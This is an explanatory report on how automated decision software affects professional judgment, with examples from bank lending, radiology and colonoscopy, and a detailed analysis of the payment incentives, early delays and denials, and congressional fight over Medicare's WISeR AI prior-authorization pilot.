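### Loan consultants who lost their decisions

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) examines a more complete loss of authority. A large banking group had let software decide on private loans of up to $100,000. Consultants entered the customer's details, announced the result and followed a guide the system generated. They could not change the decision or see how the software had reached it. In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at the bank, and 11 people at the software's supplier.

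Experienced consultants had seen themselves as creative problem solvers, and one compared the job to that of a mayor or a pastor. Most now felt deskilled, "more like a data entry assistant," as one put it. The bank had also moved front-desk staff into the same job, which made the veterans' training seem less valuable. The newcomers were much happier. The software let them do respected work without years of preparation, and one said "you can't actually make mistakes" because the system made the decisions.

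Some veterans learned to trick the software. It rejected people who had only recently arrived in Germany but did not check how long they had lived there, so a consultant could change one year to two and get an approval. One admitted doing this partly to regain some influence. Newcomers, by contrast, preferred to show disappointed customers the system's rejection, which ended the discussion.

A nurse who enters data for prior authorization software could do what the veterans did by recording six weeks of physical therapy for the man with back pain when he had completed only four. He would get his scan, but the insurer would count the request as an automatic approval, so her disagreement would not appear in the override rate. She would also have falsified his record, even though she could have got him the scan honestly by citing his dragging foot.

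The study shows how loss of authority can affect skilled workers, but prior authorization differs because reviewers can overrule the software, and many state laws depend on their willingness to do so. Strich and colleagues also studied only one company, relied mainly on what people told them, and did not test whether either group's behavior improved lending decisions. The bank reported fewer defaults after the change, so the veterans' judgment may have been less accurate than they believed.

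An insurer could test whether its directors override software to assert their expertise. In training exercises, it would randomly split them into two groups and show both the same correct recommendation, labeled as a nurse's for one group and as software's for the other. If directors reversed it more often when they thought it came from software, the label was influencing them. Ordinary distrust of software could have the same effect, so researchers would need to ask each director beforehand how central judging cases was to their sense of the profession. They could then see whether the directors who valued it most were the most likely to reverse the recommendation labeled as software's.

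Automation bias and haste can also lead a reviewer to accept a bad recommendation, so deference needs a different test. An insurer could plant wrong denials among training files, then tell half its medical directors that each decision letter will carry their own name and the other half that it will carry only the company's. Time pressure and automation bias should affect both groups about equally. If the named directors catch more errors, reviewers probably defer in part because the decision does not feel like theirs.

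### Radiologists who kept theirs

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a study of 40 radiologists who had full authority over the final diagnosis. Starting in January 2019, the researchers watched them for more than 500 hours over ten months in three departments of an American teaching hospital. Each radiologist examined the images, formed an opinion and then clicked to see the AI's answer. The answer usually differed from the radiologist's and came without reasons.

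Radiologists looking for lung cancer took these disagreements seriously. They zoomed in on the spot the software had marked, scrolled through neighboring layers of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older images. In one case the software marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. He investigated, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Checking the software had become part of their skilled work, and they valued it.

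In breast imaging, radiologists typically evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. They glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed most of them. Radiologists who estimated children's bone age also rarely changed their minds. They had only one X-ray and a textbook to consult, so when they disagreed with the software, they looked at the same X-ray again.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that professionals are more willing to question an AI's answer when it can reduce their doubt, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to check it against. Time alone can't explain the difference, because the lung specialists were under pressure too. This is a reason for insurers to give reviewers the whole record along with the recommendation, since a medical director who has only a summary and four minutes is more like the doctors who had one X-ray.

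Not engaging with the software may have very different consequences at an insurer. A radiologist who ignored the software still had an opinion formed before seeing its result, but a medical director who sees the recommendation first may have no independent opinion to rely on. The software's results also differed from the radiologists' opinions in most cases, which gave them constant practice in questioning it. Results from Anterior's software differed from nurses' only 6 percent of the time, and reviewers who seldom see a conflict may not develop the habit of questioning the software.

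The researchers could not establish which department used AI best, because they lacked full information on how patients fared later. The breast specialists may have been right to dismiss marks that would have led to needless tests. The tools also predate the language models insurers now use.

### Losing skill through lack of practice

A reviewer who wants to disagree with the software still needs the skill to find its mistakes. Some of the best-known evidence that medical skill may fade when doctors use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The centers turned the software on or off by date, so the same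 doctors still did some examinations without it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

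This was an observational study, and no center went without the software for comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients could have reduced the detection rate.

The examinations that used the software raise the same doubt. Doctors found growths in 25.3 percent of them, compared with 28.4 percent of examinations before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. If doctors' skills and the mix of patients had stayed the same, the software should have raised the rate. Doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without the software.

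Three months is also a short time to lose an ability these doctors had built up over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American.

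The risk to the skills of insurers' reviewers depends on which tasks the software takes over. A nurse who receives only the files that software could not approve still reads charts all day and may get better at hard ones. A newly hired nurse, however, never sees the easy files from which her colleagues learned what an ordinary case looks like. Software that summarizes records poses a greater risk to experienced nurses, because they no longer practice searching charts for details such as a physical therapist's note that a patient's foot drags.

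To measure the loss, an insurer could have reviewers judge 50 old files unaided before it introduced a tool, and 50 comparable files six months later. Reviewers in an office without the tool would do the same, providing the comparison that the Polish study lacked. If only the first group got worse, the tool would be the likely cause. The insurer could then repeat the test after telling reviewers to search with particular care. If their scores recovered, the decline was probably due more to reduced attention than to lost ability.

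Widespread loss of skill would also weaken blind second review, the best method of checking reviewers. This method depends on clinicians who can judge a file without software, and insurers would probably recruit them from the same workforce.

### Job satisfaction and leaving the job

Whether clinicians welcome software depends on which part of their work they want to get rid of. Physician advisors are doctors who help hospitals document medical necessity and contest insurers' denials. Khouli (2026), in *AI Won't Replace Physician Advisors. It Will Replace Their Paperwork*, writes that the advisors he talks to are exhausted and want AI to take over some of the reading and drafting, and that they do not fear being replaced. He says this work takes one to two hours per case by hand and less than ten minutes with AI. He believes the change would leave advisors more time for complex cases and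 calls with insurers.

Khouli co-founded a company that sells software for this work, and he based his impressions partly on questions after his own conference talk. A webinar announcement, Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *When Humans + AI Actually Work (and When They Don’t)* (2026), similarly describes the advisor's role as moving from "reactive firefighter to strategic clinical leader." Neither source is a survey, and people who attend talks about AI may be unusually interested in using it.

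Even if most advisors agree, insurers' reviewers may not. An advisor can use a saved hour to contest another denial, which helps the hospital and possibly a patient, but a medical director may just be given more files, especially at a company that scores its doctors on output, as Cigna did when Debby Day worked there. Khouli also expects AI to help hospitals file appeals that they used to abandon, and insurers' clinicians would have to answer them.

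Some reviewers who dislike the new work will leave, and that can change an insurer's decisions even if nobody who stays changes her mind. Suppose ten medical directors review equal numbers of recommendations. Five override 8 percent and five override 2 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If three of the first group quit and the insurer replaces them with people who override 2 percent, the average becomes

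(2 × 8 + 8 × 2) ÷ 10 = 3.2 percent.

The insurer might think its software had improved or its doctors had learned to trust it. To find out whether departures caused the change, it would need to track each director's rate, record who left and why, and compare its turnover with that of departments that had not adopted the software. The effect on patients would depend on whether the three who left had been catching errors or reversing correct recommendations.

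The bank that Strich and colleagues studied had trouble finding qualified loan consultants, and the software let it fill the job with less experienced staff. Insurers have less freedom to do this with denials, because many states require medical directors to be licensed physicians. But according to ProPublica, insurers otherwise generally decide who is qualified, and an anesthesiologist may overrule a patient's oncologist. A reviewer with little experience of a disease may welcome software that seems to offer more expertise, as the bank's newcomers did.

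### Whether the nearest clinician takes the blame

Reviewers may also resent being responsible for decisions they barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to the failure. This blame protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

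One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing through the reactor. Their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the readings they relied on were misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the pipe problem that set off the accident, but chose not to shut the reactor down. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish argues that this attention to the operators obscured the mistakes of designers, managers and regulators, not that the operators made none.

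A medical director who denies a back scan is in a similar position if the vendor's summary left out the patient's dragging foot and a manager gave her four minutes to read it.

Murphy's case gives some support to Elish. S.B. complained to Arizona's insurance department, which found no violation by the insurer. Under state law, the department could help her only if the insurer failed to pay for necessary care often enough to show a general business practice. The medical board could act on a single denial, but only against the doctor, and it pursued Murphy, the insurer's employee, over the same decision.

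The board voted only to send Murphy a letter of concern, though, about "an inappropriate medical decision which could have caused harm to a patient." Such a letter is advisory and does not count as discipline, although it is public and the board can use it in later proceedings. The Arizona Court of Appeals found that the letter affected none of his legal rights. A board that found serious misconduct could act against a doctor's license.

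Insurers have been more exposed to lawsuits than their doctors. InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Continue to Rely on Doctors Whose Judgments Have Been Criticized* describes cases in which patients sued the company but not the reviewing doctors, though the complaints and judgments discussed the doctors' decisions. HealthLeaders reports that in one case, a federal appeals court ruled against UnitedHealthcare over its refusal to cover treatment for a 15-year-old with severe anorexia. The judges wrote that three doctors' denial letters were "not supported by the underlying medical evidence."

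Elish's argument therefore fits professional discipline better than lawsuits. It also applies less clearly to nurses than to physicians, because the Arizona judges relied on a physician's refusal to approve care, and a nurse who passes a file on has not refused care. Their reasoning does not settle whether a licensing board could hold a nurse responsible for a summary or note that misled the physician.

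Laws that require independent judgment may leave physicians more exposed. From January 2027, a medical director in Utah who defends a denial by saying she followed the software's recommendation could be admitting that she broke the law. A log of which documents she received, which she opened and how much time she had would let a medical board tell whether she ignored the therapist's note or never had a fair chance to find it.

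## How payment incentives shape review in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot pays technology companies a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request. Medicare also requires a clinician to review every denial, so the clinician works for a company that earns more when she refuses care. That incentive remains even if she has a license, enough time and a complete file. Insurers also gain from refusing care, but their gain is harder to trace because it is mixed in with premiums and medical costs.

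### How the pilot works

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and rarely required prior authorization before January 2026, when it began using private companies to review certain requests in six states. BHM's *Industry Watch Alert* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma and Innovaccer in Ohio. Zyter covers Arizona and Virtix Health, Washington. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

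The WISeR pilot began with 13 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains that the agency chose services prone to waste or fraud and tried to avoid any that would endanger patients if delayed.

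A doctor can request approval first, or treat the patient and then bill Medicare. In the second case, Medicare holds the claim while a company reviews the records. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should normally decide a prior authorization request within three days, or two if it is urgent.

Software may approve a request by itself. Before a company issues a "non-affirmation," the pilot's term for a denial, a clinician must confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide does not expressly bar software from recommending the denial, so the clinician may be confirming the software's recommendation.

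After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has warned the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provided the care, billed for it and had the claim refused. A patient who gives up on the requested care after the first denial therefore has no refused claim to appeal.

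### What the company earns from a denial

For each denial that stands, CMS calculates

payment = B × (1 − D) × 0.25 × Q.

B is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area for a visit that included the service. D is the proportion of such claims that Medicare's regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS deducts it because it would have saved that money anyway. Q is 1, 0.95 or 0.9, depending on the company's quality score. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reported a share of up to 20 percent, but the guide sets it at 25 percent.

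Suppose Medicare usually pays $2,000 for an injection visit, its contractors used to refuse 3 percent of the claims, and the company has a top quality score. The company earns

$2,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 × 1 = $485

for a denial and nothing for an approval. It loses the $485 if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company then approves the request. It also loses the money if the doctor provides the care anyway and an appeal succeeds, even if Medicare has already paid the company.

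Now suppose the denial is wrong, and that anyone who contests it, by resubmission or appeal, will win. The clinician's review costs the company $50 more than an automatic approval would have, and handling a challenge costs another $100. If a share a of such denials is contested, the company's average gain from each is

$485 × (1 − a) − $50 − $100 × a.

| Share of wrong denials contested | Average gain from one more wrong denial |
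|---|---|
| 0% | $435 |
| 10% | $377 |
| 50% | $143 |
| 75% | −$4 |
| 100% | −$150 |

In this example, the company profits from wrong denials until about 74 percent of them are contested. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. They probably contest more in WISeR, where resubmitting a request is easier than filing an appeal, but they would have to contest far more to make wrong denials unprofitable. The 74 percent threshold depends on the invented costs and would be lower for a cheaper service. If the average payment were $400, a denial would earn $97, and the company would lose money once about a quarter of its wrong denials were contested.

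The quality score does little to weaken the incentive to deny requests. The worst score reduces payments by 10 percent, to $436.50 in the example, and a company could recover the loss by denying 11 percent more requests. CMS's power to withhold all payment or expel a company from the pilot is a much stronger deterrent, if companies expect the agency to use it.

A Medicare Advantage insurer may have an even stronger reason than a WISeR company to refuse a particular injection, because it keeps the full $2,000 rather than a quarter of it. But the insurer also pays if the patient later needs surgery, and it can lose members who are unhappy with their care. A WISeR company faces neither risk, and its payment formula does not deduct what Medicare later spends on other treatment.

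The guide sets how Medicare pays the company but doesn't cover how the company pays its clinicians. A clinician on a fixed salary may gain nothing from a denial, but her employer still chooses whom to hire, how many files to assign and whose work to praise. If she reviews 1,000 injection requests and denies 500 instead of 400, the company earns up to $48,500 more. Cigna managers scored medical directors on speed even without a payment formula like this one. A WISeR company could also score its clinicians, and the formula would give it a reason to favor those who deny more.

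The incentive may also affect the software. If the program misses a sentence in the file that supports the patient's request, it sends the file to a clinician, and the company gets another chance to earn a fee. Better software would approve the request immediately. The company would then earn no fee and save only the cost of the clinician's review, which is $50 in the example.

### Medicare's case for the pilot

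Doctors have a financial incentive too, since traditional Medicare pays them more when they do more. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) presents this incentive as the basic argument for the pilot, though it calls the pilot a failure so far. An unnecessary operation also exposes the patient to pain and complications, so a correct denial can protect the patient as well as the budget.

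CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites results from earlier prior authorization programs. After Medicare began requiring approval for five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, its half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. When it required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

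These results support prior authorization, but not paying reviewers per denial. CMS calls the share-of-savings arrangement "novel." The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in the November 2026 *Newsweek* article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that its safeguards discourage wrong denials. A clinician reviews each denial, and auditors check whether decisions follow Medicare's criteria. A company can't collect again each time it denies a resubmitted request, and it has to pay for reviewing every resubmission. This gives it a reason to get the first decision right if it expects the doctor to resubmit, but little reason if it expects the doctor to give up.

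The pilot may also save less than intended. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the covered services, and that spending rose mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not directly change. CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time, so lower spending on them would not by itself show that the reviews worked.

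### Delays and denials in the first months

Most of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on October 27.

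The October release included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies, along with some of their replies. Hanson summarizes both.

| Letter | Company | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog |
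| February 20 | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working, despite an extension to February 5 | None in the release |
| February 27 | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a compressed start; said it met deadlines as of February 28 |
| March 17 | Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the release |

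CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that the agency also ordered a plan from Virtix for missing review deadlines. CMS was therefore using some of the oversight powers it had reserved, but the pilot was already handling real patients' requests.

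One prior authorization request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF cites. In March, doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited, and one office had waited more than six weeks on some cases for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, described by Hanson, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

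*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the new requirement meant extra travel for Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle rancher in Oklahoma. He used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he needed approval, and he had to return about a month later, so the two trips took ten hours of driving. He skipped a third appointment, which he said was only to fill out a form about how he felt.

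Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to a March 30 status report that EFF describes. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Medicare Advantage plans deny a far smaller share of requests, but those requests cover all kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected that doctors overused them.

The headline of *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026), published October 1, gives a much smaller figure of 5,944 denials and attributes it to the lawsuit. This figure can't be the pilot's total if two companies had already denied more than 20,000 requests by the end of March. It may refer to one company or a shorter period.

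Even the larger count does not show how many patients went without care. A doctor can resubmit a request several times, so one patient may account for several denials if the count includes resubmissions. Some denied patients will have received approval later. Companies may also deny a request because of a technical error or missing documents, which were probably common when doctors were new to the process.

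In early December 2026, any figure for how many of the year's denials stood would be provisional. For a request denied between July and September 2026, CMS allows resubmissions that could cancel the company's payment until as late as January 27, 2027. Appeals can take longer because they begin only after the doctor has billed for the care.

### Which failures the payment formula could explain

Most of the problems CMS raised in its letters involved sending decisions to doctors rather than making them. Genzeon had hundreds of decision letters outstanding, and Zyter had sent none. The Washington State Medical Association (WSMA, 2026) reported that some practices could not get paid despite valid approvals because of unresolved discrepancies. Patients would face these delays even if clinicians judged every file correctly.

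Staffing and preparation contributed too. In slides from mid-2026, Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) reported 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails each weekday, 70 percent of them requests for a status update. This was well above the company's projections. According to EFF, about a month before the launch Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the start date, and Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

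That plan fits poorly with the simplest version of the critics' case. A company that approves everything earns nothing under the formula, so Innovaccer was prepared to give up income, at least for a time, rather than deny requests it could not review properly. Companies also earn nothing from lost letters or broken portals. But the formula may have made delays worse by giving companies little reason to spend money on approving requests quickly. An approval earns nothing whether it takes a day or a month, and poor quality scores, which include timeliness, reduce payments by at most 10 percent.

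The evidence of bad judgment is weaker and mostly concerns Virtix. CMS questioned the company's denial patterns in a letter, and Washington hospitals told their association that denials were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to Sen. Cantwell's office. The hospitals aren't neutral, because they lose money when Medicare refuses to cover a procedure. CMS has less reason to exaggerate, because the pilot is its own program, but it did not establish that the denials were wrong.

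Virtix's high denial rate could be due to the formula's influence on its reviewers, incomplete files from Washington's doctors, or a stricter reading of Medicare's criteria than other companies used. All six companies work under the same formula, so comparing them cannot separate its effect from the other causes. To do that, CMS would need to pay some reviewers a fixed fee per request instead of a share of the savings, assign requests to the two groups at random, and have independent clinicians reread a sample of both groups' decisions. If reviewers paid from the savings denied more requests and more of their denials were wrong, the payment method would be the likely cause.

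Hanson cautions that the letters do not establish that patients lost medically necessary care. They cover only the first three months, when the companies' systems were least reliable. A company that has fixed its letters and portal could still deny too many requests, and that would be harder to notice because doctors would no longer complain about the delays.

### What is known about the clinicians

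CMS requires reviewing clinicians to have expertise relevant to the service, such as a board-certified orthopedic surgeon reviewing a resubmitted request for knee arthroscopy. Virtix Health tells doctors that its technology does not issue denials and that qualified clinicians review every one. The company also says in *WISeR in Practice*, a set of answers to doctors' questions, that doctors may ask its physicians about their background and specialty during a call. That helps doctors who have a call, but it does not tell the public who reviewed the other denials.

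Neither EFF's September account of the records nor Hanson's article reports how many clinicians each company used, how long they spent on a file, or how often they rejected the software's conclusion. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether Virtix's clinicians examined each request or mostly confirmed the software's findings.

In its request for applications, CMS said companies might have to report their approvals, denials, decision times, resubmissions and reversals. The list leaves room for other measures but does not mention disagreements between clinicians and software. If clinicians often approved requests that the software had recommended denying, that would be good evidence that they were willing to act against the company's financial interest. If they rarely did, the result would be as ambiguous as any low override rate.

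CMS also planned to audit whether companies' decisions followed Medicare's coverage rules. Those audits would be most useful if CMS published separate error rates for approvals and denials, because the payment formula rewards a company for wrong denials but not for wrong approvals.

### The fight in Congress

Critics objected to the pilot's legal basis as well as its effects. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. According to Hanson, GAO wrote that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the companies. GAO was deciding a question of procedure and did not find that the companies had improperly denied care.

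On May 20, Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal the pilot under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent rule and gave opponents a way to force a vote. Such a resolution can avoid a Senate filibuster if it meets certain conditions (Medicare Policy Initiative, *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, 2026). In June, Democrats also asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

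In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up the resolution. Some Republicans also opposed the pilot, however. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the money.

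CMS may expand the pilot. EFF describes an internal plan from June 2025 that lists cancer treatment, air ambulances and MRI scans as possible additions, along with services for which patients would need faster decisions. If CMS added MRI scans, a company that earns money only if it refuses the scan could review the request of a Medicare patient with back pain and a dragging foot.
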